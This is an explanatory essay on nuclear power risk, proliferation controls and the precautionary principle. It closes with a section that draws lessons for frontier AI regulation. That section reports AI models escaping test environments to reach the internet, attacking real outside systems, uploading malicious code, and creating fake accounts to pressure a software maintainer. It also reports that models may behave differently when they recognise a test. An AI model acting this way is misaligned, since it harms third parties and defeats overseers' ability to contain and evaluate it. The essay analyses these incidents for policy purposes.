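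Controls on civil nuclear trade clearly mattered in two of those ten, South Korea and Taiwan. In both, the threat to withdraw American military protection probably mattered at least as much. Other countries stopped for different reasons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry and opened their plants to each other's inspectors. In Australia, Gorton lost office and the next government shelved the planned reactor.

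Controls may also have discouraged countries from trying at all, which is much harder to detect. Sweden considered a bomb in the 1950s and early 1960s and planned to make the plutonium in its civil reactors. It found that this would mean misusing American heavy water, and later that cheaper reactors would need American fuel. Miller counts this dependence on the United States as one significant reason among several that Sweden gave up the idea.

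Most countries, though, seem never to have wanted the bomb very much. Of the 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes but never sought weapons, only four had seriously considered it. Canada could have built a bomb from the late 1940s but chose not to. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that most governments regarded nuclear weapons as a waste of money and talent, and that this is a major reason the weapons spread so slowly. Potter's *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* criticises forecasters for ignoring research on why countries gave up the bomb.

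The forecasts of 15 to 25 nuclear states within a dozen years were therefore probably too high even for a world without the controls of the 1970s. They were not absurd in 1963, when no treaty banned countries without the bomb from building it and several American allies were considering doing so. Wohlstetter's warning has held up better, because it was about how close countries could get to having a bomb. By one count that Miller cites, 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programmes.

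The controls also failed several times. South Africa and Pakistan both used their energy programmes to justify plants that made material for bombs. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities. In 2008 it persuaded the other suppliers to let India buy civil nuclear technology, although India had kept its weapons. WISE International regards this as a sign to other American allies that any penalties would be short-lived.

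### Iran

Iran is the most serious current test of these controls. The United States gave it civil nuclear help from 1957 to 1979, including a research reactor. According to Fuhrmann's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iranian scientists secretly experimented with separating plutonium between 1988 and 1992, using fuel pellets irradiated in that reactor. Iran later built large enrichment plants, citing its right to civil nuclear technology under the NPT. Yet its only working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on fuel from Russia, which agreed to take the used fuel back.

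By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. Over 12 days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts.

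Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA expected them to return under an interim deal between Iran and the United States, according to Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. In November the agency still did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States have demanded that Iran restore access, and nobody outside the country can verify its stock of enriched uranium, according to Israel National News's *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

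Iran's history supports the warnings about enrichment and the use of civilian programmes as cover much more strongly than it supports the case against power reactors. Closing the power reactor at Bushehr would do nothing about the missing uranium, and a country can run a secret enrichment plant without having any reactors. Inspectors and sanctions gave other governments years of notice and helped produce a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's programme, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

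## How to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger

Governments had to decide what to do about reactors before anyone knew how often cores would melt or how many countries would build bombs. They could act on a false alarm, or they could miss a danger by ignoring or understating a real harm and taking no precautions. Trying hard to avoid one error makes the other more likely, so it helps to have a way to compare the harm each does.

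### The decision rule

On average, a precaution is worth taking if

p × L × s > C

- p is the probability that the harm happens without the precaution, over a period such as a year.
- L is the size of the loss if it happens.
- s is the share of the expected loss that the precaution prevents, from 0 to 1.
- C is the cost of the precaution over the same period, including any harm it does.

The cost of a precaution and the loss it guards against have to be in the same unit, such as lives or dollars. Dividing the cost by the amount of loss the precaution would prevent gives the probability above which it is worth taking. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent half of a $200 million loss. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 100. Someone facing a 5 per cent chance should take it, even though 19 times out of 20 the loss would not have happened. Acting on a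 warning can be sensible even if the warning turns out to be wrong, so counting false alarms cannot show whether a society is too cautious.

Hazards are also usually a matter of degree. The National Academies make this point about an earlier scheme that sorted substances into those that cause cancer and those that don't. Reactors pose some danger, and the dispute is over how much.

The rule treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths as equal to one certain death, but many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the example that most people choose a certain loss of $20 over a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs 20 cents less on average.

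### The sum for one reactor

A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 70 per cent of capacity makes about 6.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Suppose the precaution is not building the reactor. Then s is 1, because there is no risk of a meltdown. If a coal plant supplies the electricity instead, C is about 150 deaths a year at the European rate of 25 per TWh. For L, we can use the deaths projected from Chernobyl, which are 4,000 among the people most exposed, or 16,000 across Europe.

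Dividing 4,000 by 150 gives about 27, so leaving the reactor unbuilt saves lives only if an accident that kills 4,000 people happens more often than once in 27 reactor-years. For an accident that kills 16,000, the threshold is once in 107 reactor-years. The table gives the thresholds for other death rates and for a toll of 60,000, the highest in the *TORCH* report on Chernobyl.

| What replaces the reactor | Deaths a year | Break-even, 4,000 killed | Break-even, 16,000 killed | Break-even, 60,000 killed |
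|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, highest revised rate (224 per TWh) | About 1,400 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 44 |
| Coal, European rate (25) | About 150 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 107 | 1 in 400 |
| Gas (3) | About 18 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 3,300 |

The world has had one accident on the scale of Chernobyl in more than 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, such accidents would cause an average of at most 0.8 deaths per reactor each year. To prefer coal to nuclear power, someone would have to consider a death from a reactor accident at least 190 times as bad as a death from coal smoke. For gas, the ratio would have to be at least 23.

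Much more pessimistic assumptions give the same ranking. If cores melted once in 4,000 reactor-years, as they have so far, and every melt killed 60,000 people, each reactor would cause 15 deaths a year, slightly fewer than gas. Nuclear power becomes deadlier than gas only with the NRC's estimate for American reactors in the 1970s, one melt in 430 reactor-years. If each of those melts had killed 16,000 people, a reactor would have caused 37 deaths a year, twice as many as gas but a quarter as many as coal. But the one American core melt of that decade probably killed at most one person.

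But if customers didn't need the electricity, leaving the reactor unbuilt caused no deaths, and even a tiny risk of an accident was a reason not to build it.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, applies the same death rates to the whole United States. Replacing coal with reactors for 20 per cent of the country's electricity would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, while replacing gas would prevent about 2,000. AI Impacts attributes these deaths to American regulation, but regulation was only one of the reasons reactors weren't built. Preventing 20,000 deaths a year would also require replacing practically every American coal plant, since coal supplied only about 20 per cent of the country's electricity by 2022.

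### Land, homes and money

Deaths are only part of the harm a reactor accident does. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant at Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, about $190 billion.

Applying the rule to both deaths and financial losses requires a dollar value for each life. The NRC's recent example of a reasonable ceiling on safety spending is equivalent to about $10 million per death prevented. At that value, an accident that kills 4,000 people and does $190 billion of other damage costs $230 billion. For each missing reactor, coal deaths cost $1.5 billion a year and gas deaths about $184 million. The break-even rate is therefore one accident in about 150 reactor-years against coal, and one in 1,250 against gas.

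Chernobyl and Fukushima were both accidents on roughly this scale, a rate of about one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate the reactor is still the better choice, though its margin over gas is only about eightfold. The margin also depends on the value placed on a life. Most people who die of air pollution are old, and if someone valued the years each of them loses at $1 million instead of $10 million, the reactor and the gas plant would be about even.

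These sums leave out construction costs. The median American reactor of 1987 cost more to build than a well-run one, and interest on the difference at 10 per cent comes to about $186 million a year. That could cancel a badly built reactor's whole advantage over a gas plant, though not over a coal plant.

Closing a finished reactor is harder to justify, because the owner has already paid for it. AI Impacts reports that shutting half of Germany's nuclear capacity added $1.6 billion a year in running costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths a year. Less waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth $0.2 billion a year. Even without counting the deaths, the costs were 17 times the benefits. These figures seem to come from an early draft of *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, and the published version gives a lower total.

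When a nuclear accident empties a town, people lose their homes and neighbours at once, and no sum of money fully measures that loss. Coal smoke harms people across whole countries, and few of them ever know the cause. Someone could reasonably give extra weight to harm concentrated on one community, but it would take a great deal of extra weight to make coal preferable to nuclear power.

### What a careful person could have known in 1975

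Most of these figures did not exist in 1975. A careful person could use Rasmussen's new estimate of how often reactor cores would melt. Anyone who doubted it could fall back on a cruder upper limit from the record up to 1965, about one catastrophe in 500 reactor-years. Estimates of worst-case deaths ranged from 3,400 in the government's 1957 study to 45,000 in drafts of its update, which the AEC released in 1973.

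| Belief about reactors | Deaths a year per reactor |
|---|---|
| One melt in 20,000 reactor-years, each killing 3,300 (Rasmussen's worst case for early deaths) | 0.2 |
| One catastrophe in 500 reactor-years, each killing 3,400 | 7 |
| One catastrophe in 500 reactor-years, each killing 45,000 | 90 |

Estimates for coal were almost as uncertain. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's outside safety advisers cited an estimate that generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity from coal in 1975 had caused 10 to 200 deaths. At that rate, generating as much electricity from coal as one reactor produces in a year would cause 6 to 120 deaths.

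A reactor was safer than coal on Rasmussen's figures, and probably on the middle row of the table. It was more dangerous than coal on the last row, unless coal's toll was near the top of its range. But that row combines the highest accident rate consistent with the record with the worst accident anyone had calculated, so a careful person would not have treated it as the likeliest case.

The evidence against coal smoke was already substantial. British officials had blamed about 4,000 deaths on the London smog of December 1952. In 1970 the economists Lester Lave and Eugene Seskin reported in *Science* that death rates were higher in American cities with dirtier air. Because they compared whole cities, they could not allow for how much each person smoked. In 1974 Harvard researchers began a study that followed individuals in six cities, so they could allow for smoking. They did not publish the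 main result until 1993, when they reported that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest.

In 1975, someone who preferred coal to reactors for the sake of public health was going against the balance of the evidence, but the question was not settled. That position soon became harder to defend. In the late 1970s, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared the health effects of coal and nuclear power, from mining to waste disposal, and presented the results at numerous public hearings. A review of five such comparisons for the commission's advisers found that the assessed risks of nuclear power were no greater than those of the main alternatives, though parts of every fuel's risk were hard to quantify. The advisers wrote in 1980 that only fairly pessimistic assumptions made the risks of nuclear power comparable to those of coal and oil.

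### When it pays to wait

A government can sometimes wait before deciding whether to act. Waiting is more valuable when better information is coming and one of the choices can't be undone.

A hypothetical technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and saving 20 lives, and a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and killing 100 people. Starting now would save 8 lives on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). If a year of tests would show whether it is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting would save 16.2 lives on average (0.9 × 18), so it's better to wait. But if people could stop the dangerous version after it had killed only 10, starting now would save 17 on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10), slightly more than waiting.

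Neither building nuclear plants nor burning coal instead was fully reversible. Owners can shut a reactor, but they can't easily clean fallout from a forest or get back the billions they spent on construction. Coal smoke kills people, and the carbon dioxide from burning coal stays in the air for centuries. It also isn't clear what should count as irreversible. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel, points out that Steel calls damage irreversible if it takes a long time to heal but doesn't say how long.

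In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists called for a halt to new operating licences over emergency cooling. If coal replaced a finished reactor, each year of delay would have caused about 150 deaths. Over a reactor's 40-year life, a one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it prevented roughly one accident that kills 4,000 people per 1,100 years of reactor operation. Better emergency cooling alone probably could not have achieved that.

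The AEC could also have kept the reactors running while it paid for the cooling tests in Idaho, then applied the results to them. Some precautions of this kind were very cheap. The fire protection that regulators ordered after Browns Ferry cost about $1 million a plant. If a meltdown would destroy a $1 billion reactor, that spending pays for itself by lowering the chance of a meltdown over the plant's life by 0.1 percentage points, even before counting harm to the public.

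Officials faced a similar choice in 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. Hansen and Tickner (2013) describe the case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study for the European Environment Agency. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. One government adviser suggested making a vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought delivery would then take too long, because in 1957 the flu had already spread widely by the time about a quarter of the vaccine had been used. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate everyone.

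About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others, and the government suspended the programme.

This was a false alarm, but it was a reasonable bet under the decision rule. The programme's budget was $135 million, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 per cent. Storing the vaccine might still have been better, but the advisers never properly debated it.

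### What false alarms do to trust

A false alarm can also make people ignore the next warning, which adds to C. The press harshly criticised the swine flu programme, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

Tornado warnings provide some of the few measurements of the effect of false alarms, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and most are false. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States and found that a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. Tornadoes are frequent enough for people to learn how reliable the warnings are. Nobody has a comparable record for reactor accidents, so the effect of a false alarm about nuclear power is mostly guesswork.

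False reassurance also damages trust, as the AEC found after it hid the update of its 1957 study. The risk of losing trust is therefore more a reason for critics and officials to state their uncertainty than to keep quiet.

### How many alleged false alarms were false

Hansen and Tickner studied how often governments regulate a danger that turns out not to exist. They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms or over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the suspected risk was absent. The counts below come from their list.

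| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The complaint considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution created, or would have created, another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of food irradiation, and extra planting of corn in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, and that fear of a false alarm should not prevent justified precautions.

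The review is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. Its cases came largely from a few authors who thought governments over-regulated, so the result shows how well their complaints hold up but not what share of all warnings are false. Four of the 88 cases, about 5 per cent, were judged false alarms, but the share would be 41 per cent if all 32 disputed cases turned out to be false alarms too.

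Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling many uncertain risks real. For example, that version counted the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real, and it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. By that standard, tiny doses of radiation would count as a real risk because no safe dose is known.

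Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power and Three Mile Island among the complaints that considered only part of the risk. They reason that radioactive waste and high costs also helped stop reactors, and that utilities were already cancelling or delaying them before the accident. They are right about the history, but under this test a policy with several motives can hardly ever be a false alarm, even if its main justification was wrong. They quote the argument that the United States turned to fossil fuels as a result, but never estimate how many deaths the change caused. They also write that Rasmussen's estimates ignored human error, although his study identified it as a major cause of meltdowns.

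Their definition excludes another kind of false alarm, a warning that greatly exaggerates a real danger. Several of the warnings about nuclear power did this.

### The precautionary principle

Many treaties and laws apply the precautionary principle to uncertain dangers. Under its mild form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. A stronger form, which environmentalists adopted at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

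Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle is useless because it forbids every option. A country that bans reactors because they might cause a catastrophe will probably burn more fossil fuel, which might cause a different catastrophe, so the principle rules out both the reactors and the ban. Sunstein argues that people miss this because they look at only one of the risks. They notice losses more than forgone benefits, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect how likely those dangers are.

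Ahteensuu (2007) argues in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* that charges of vagueness, incoherence and harmful side effects are not grounds for abandoning the principle altogether. Steel, who also defends the principle, takes the incoherence charge more seriously in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* and rejects most of the usual answers to it. One answer is to apply the principle only to dangers supported by enough evidence. But coal smoke meets any standard of evidence that reactor accidents meet, so the contradiction remains.

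Another defender, Stephen Gardiner, says governments should avoid the worst possible outcome only if they know nothing about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to work and has very minor drawbacks, and every alternative risks catastrophe. Steel objects that such decisions are easy even without this rule. The choice between reactors and coal doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, since giving up reactors had substantial drawbacks.

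Steel proposes two tests to keep precautions proportionate. A version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against the precaution it calls for, and among the precautions that pass this test, it should prefer the cheaper ones. A rule against anything that might plausibly kill thousands of people fails the first test if it bans reactors and coal replaces them, because burning coal might plausibly kill thousands too. A rule that requires better emergency cooling passes, because the cooling equipment does not threaten thousands of people.

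This answers Sunstein only if the principle counts the steady deaths from coal as the same kind of harm as an accident. Burning coal in place of running one reactor kills about 4,500 people over 30 years, but never many at once. If only sudden disasters count as catastrophes, the principle favors coal without contradiction, and more people die. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related complaint, that Steel never properly defines a catastrophe or explains how to compare one that harms health with one that harms the economy.

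A precaution can also cause deaths by raising electricity prices. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's reactors shut down one after another, and utilities replaced their output by burning expensive imported fuel. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts, up to 38 per cent. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The study estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities that hold 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the total would be about 4,600, twice the number of disaster-related deaths that Fukushima Prefecture has recognised.

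The estimate is less certain than a count of deaths because Japan also ran campaigns to save electricity, and people who turned down their heating for that reason may account for some of the deaths. But the estimate points to a harm that comparisons of pollution and accidents leave out. In the United States, abandoning reactors could have raised or lowered electricity bills. A utility that cancelled an overpriced reactor early may have kept its customers' bills lower, but Long Island's households paid extra for a reactor that never supplied them with power.

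## What the nuclear case shows about warnings over AI

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier models, warn that these systems could help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and might escape human control. People who want governments to act on these warnings cite the history of nuclear power, and so do people who think the warnings are overblown.

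### Four uses of the comparison

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng cites nuclear power as an example of the harm alarm can do. He writes that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, and that overblown safety concerns then stifled it and led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. Fossil fuel interests did lobby against reactors, and coal was far deadlier than nuclear power. But the best evidence of their influence dates from after Chernobyl, when American utilities had long since stopped ordering reactors. Millions of deaths is a much more plausible estimate for the slow growth of nuclear power worldwide, from all causes, than for the effect of the warnings.

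Ng also described a British study of which messages turn people against AI. Warnings of human extinction mostly failed, while warnings about warfare, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children worked better. The Calvert Cliffs lawsuit over nuclear reactors similarly grew out of concern about warm water discharged into Chesapeake Bay, not about accidents. A backlash against AI could start with data centres, the buildings that house its computers. Some 200 environmental groups have demanded a halt to new data centres in the United States, according to *The axis of US decline*, a newsletter essay that groups opposition to data centres, AI and nuclear power together. Stopping data centres because of their water or electricity use would slow AI but would not make any model safer.

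The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, worries more about an accident than about the warnings. Its paper *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) argues that one large disaster could destroy public trust in AI, so early safety work protects the technology. It reports that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. That figure overstates what preventing the accident would have achieved, at least in the United States, where orders had collapsed by 1975. But the costliest new rules followed the accident, and the industry might have prevented it cheaply by sharing news of similar malfunctions at other plants. The argument therefore holds for the plants that were half built in 1979, but not for the whole industry.

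Others want AI companies to copy the way nuclear plants operate. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one human mistake could not lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use.

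Backup safety systems protect less when one event can disable several of them at once, as the fire at Browns Ferry and the tsunami at Fukushima did. An AI company that uses one model to monitor another could have the same problem if it trained them in similar ways and both miss the same errors. The nuclear industry also learned much of its caution by trial and error, and the risk of a core melt at American reactors fell steeply only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

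AI Impacts was looking for examples of people giving up a valuable technology because of harms that would mostly fall on others, and it studied nuclear power as one such "resisted technological temptation". It concludes that technological development is not inevitable, that small groups can block individual projects and build on that success, and that the public can react decisively to an accident, though not always wisely. Its clearest example is Italy, where a later government put the cost of giving up reactors at more than €50 billion, or about €1.8 billion a year.

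The American example is weaker, because slow demand growth and expensive credit caused much of the decline in reactor building there. AI Impacts also says it does not know whether activists made reactors expensive on purpose. And nuclear power was easier to resist than a technology without a substitute, because a country that gave up reactors could still get electricity by burning fuel or importing power.

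### The size of the worst case

Engineers could set a rough upper limit on the harm from a reactor because its core holds a known amount of radioactive material. Even in the frightening drafts of the 1960s, the highest estimate was 45,000 deaths. Nobody has a comparable upper limit for AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

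If a loss on that scale is possible, much smaller probabilities justify a precaution. The table assumes that AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a number invented for this example, and that any delay postpones the whole benefit. It shows the smallest reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would make a delay save lives on average. The 90-day wait is included because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested waiting up to that long before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

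| Delay | Lives lost to the delay | Catastrophe kills 1 million | Catastrophe kills 100 million | Catastrophe kills everyone (8.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | About 250,000 | 25 percentage points | 0.25 points | 0.003 points |
| 10 years | 10 million | Never worthwhile | 10 points | 0.12 points |

The last column strongly favours precaution, but it would favour almost any precaution. Nobody can measure a change of 0.003 percentage points, or one in 33,000, in the chance of an event that has never happened. Even with detailed records of pumps and valves, the NRC's reviewers could not say whether the agency's estimated odds of a core melt were too high or too low. The possibility of extinction is therefore a good reason to pay for precautions that plausibly work, but multiplying the harm from extinction by a guessed probability cannot settle how much to pay.

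### Near misses but no disaster

By the end of 2026, AI had a record of near misses. According to CNAS, OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known one on 21 July, after models escaped an isolated testing environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

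A separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that the misconfiguration was not the only cause. In July, with internet access on and some safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. When it later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test, so they may behave worse when they don't identify it as one.

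Critics of reactors had no evidence this direct in 1971, when they relied on a nine-inch model of a core. The AI incidents are good evidence that companies cannot yet reliably contain or control their models, but weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Engineers can estimate how close a nuclear near miss came to a core melt because they know which equipment still had to fail. Nobody has a similar list of steps from a model escaping a test to mass deaths, so nobody can say whether ten such incidents each had a one in 100 chance of ending in disaster, which would be alarming, or one in a million, which would make them a nuisance.

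The closest nuclear parallel is the Browns Ferry fire of 1975, which harmed nobody outside the plant but exposed a weakness that other plants shared. Regulators responded with cheap fire protection, and a year later most Americans with an opinion still wanted more reactors. Isolating test systems better is the same kind of response, and would be worth the money even if the larger warnings about AI proved wrong.

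*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, proposes a way to make such responses systematic. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This would give companies a common standard. However, the nuclear categories are based on known quantities of dangerous material, while agencies would have to base the AI levels on tests of what a model can do. Those tests could be misleading, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

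### What fills the gap

Giving up a reactor killed people mainly when a coal plant replaced it. AI has no obvious equivalent of coal smoke. If a company releases a model three months late, its customers use the previous model or do the work themselves. They lose the benefit the new model would have given them in those months, so the comparison with air pollution deaths is much weaker.

That loss could still be large. In a Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast cancer screening X-rays read with or without AI. The full results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the work of reading X-rays by 44 per cent.

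Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, or about one fewer for every 5,000 women. Chance could explain a difference that small. If the difference is real, a country that screens 10 million women a year would have about 2,000 more of these cancers for each year it delayed the software. Some of those women would die of a cancer that doctors could have treated earlier, but the trial did not measure deaths, so the number is unknown.

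But the Swedish radiologists used specialised software to read X-rays. A rule for frontier models need not delay such software, although a halt to all AI would. The benefits that might be lost to a frontier slowdown are harder to measure because most are still to come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei expects large gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, but still wants developers to slow down.

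A less careful developer could also take the place of one that slows down. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If that is right, a precaution that slowed only the careful companies could do harm, as the shift from nuclear power to coal did. This is an argument for applying the same rules to every frontier developer.

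### Who gives the warnings

Many of the warnings about AI come from the companies that build it, whereas in the 1970s the loudest warnings about reactors came from outside the industry, and manufacturers promised that a major meltdown could not happen. Employees of the leading AI companies, with help from two nonprofit groups, organised a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures (Scott, 2026, *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*). In September Amodei called for slower development in an essay that cited recent cyberattacks by AI models (Conley, 2026, *‘Hit the Brakes’*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the proposal.

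Insiders have seen evidence that the public has not, so their warnings deserve more weight than an outsider's. Stephen Hanauer's private doubts about reactor safety were better founded than most of what either side said in public. But insiders can also be wrong. Gofman and Tamplin, who were insiders too, gave a cancer figure that was far too high as a forecast.

Ng suspects that some big AI companies call AI dangerous in order to block open-source models, which anyone can download for free and which compete with their own products. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, answered the September call by accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting to "form a cartel", according to nuclear-news' *Trump rejects AI giants’ warnings of existential threat* (2026), which reposts a report by the Russian broadcaster RT. Sacks added that if their unreleased models were frightening, the companies could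 slow down without anyone's permission.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the parallel with the oil companies is loose. A coal or oil company that spread fear of reactors was attacking someone else's product. An AI company that says its own models might kill people risks lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. AI-related shares fell around the world on the first trading day after the September call. A company might accept those risks to keep out smaller rivals, so its motives don't establish whether it is right. The test incidents are better evidence than anything its executives say.

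Secrecy is a closer parallel. The AEC lost public trust when it hid an accident study. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The companies have disclosed more than the AEC did, but they still choose what to disclose. The groups asked for compulsory independent audits and government safety standards.

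### Rules that change midway

Backfits pushed reactors far over budget because workers had to tear out concrete, pipes and cables while the owner paid interest on an unfinished plant. AI companies can change software much more cheaply. They can add a filter or a monitor to a finished model, and if a new rule makes a training run unusable, they lose months of work rather than a decade. The cost of nuclear backfits is therefore a poor guide to what AI regulation would cost, and probably too pessimistic.

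Slow rulemaking is a more serious problem for AI than it was for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission proposed design targets for routine radioactive emissions in June 1971, and its successor adopted them in 1975. Four years was tolerable for plants that took six years or more to build. An AI rule that took four years would apply to models several generations newer than the ones its drafters had in mind.

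Ng worries more about 50 sets of state rules, and supports a White House proposal for federal law to override state limits on AI development. Ng argues that one badly drafted state law could hold back AI across the country and perhaps the world. State and local decisions about reactors had narrower effects. California's ban stopped new plants in California, and Suffolk County's refusal to plan an evacuation helped to close one plant on Long Island. An AI model is available everywhere at once, so a company may find it easier to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere than to build a separate version for that state, which could be harmful or beneficial depending on how good those rules are.

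### What can be undone

If an AI model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it from its own computers, much as an owner can shut a reactor, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations called for wider use of downloadable models, according to Scott, and more than 270 had signed the call by early August. Such models let hospitals and small companies run AI without depending on a large supplier.

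In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticises the more popular comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, partly by quoting two other experts who argue that nothing in the world of nuclear weapons resembles the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. The same is true of nuclear power, since utilities never gave reactors to their customers.

A short delay, by contrast, is easy to reverse. After a 90-day delay, the researchers, computers and data are still there, and outside testers may have learned something about the model. This is a strong reason to test models before release, especially before a company publishes one for download.

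Long halts are harder to undo than short ones. When American utilities stopped ordering reactors, the manufacturers lost recent construction experience, and this hurt the Vogtle project in Georgia decades later. A ten-year halt to frontier AI development might similarly scatter its research teams, though the knowledge would survive in published papers and existing models.

### Foreign competition

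When the United States stopped ordering reactors and France did not, France got cleaner air. The United States lost some influence over the nuclear trade, but French reactors did not make Americans less secure. President Donald Trump sees AI as a different kind of contest. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in September, adding that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way.

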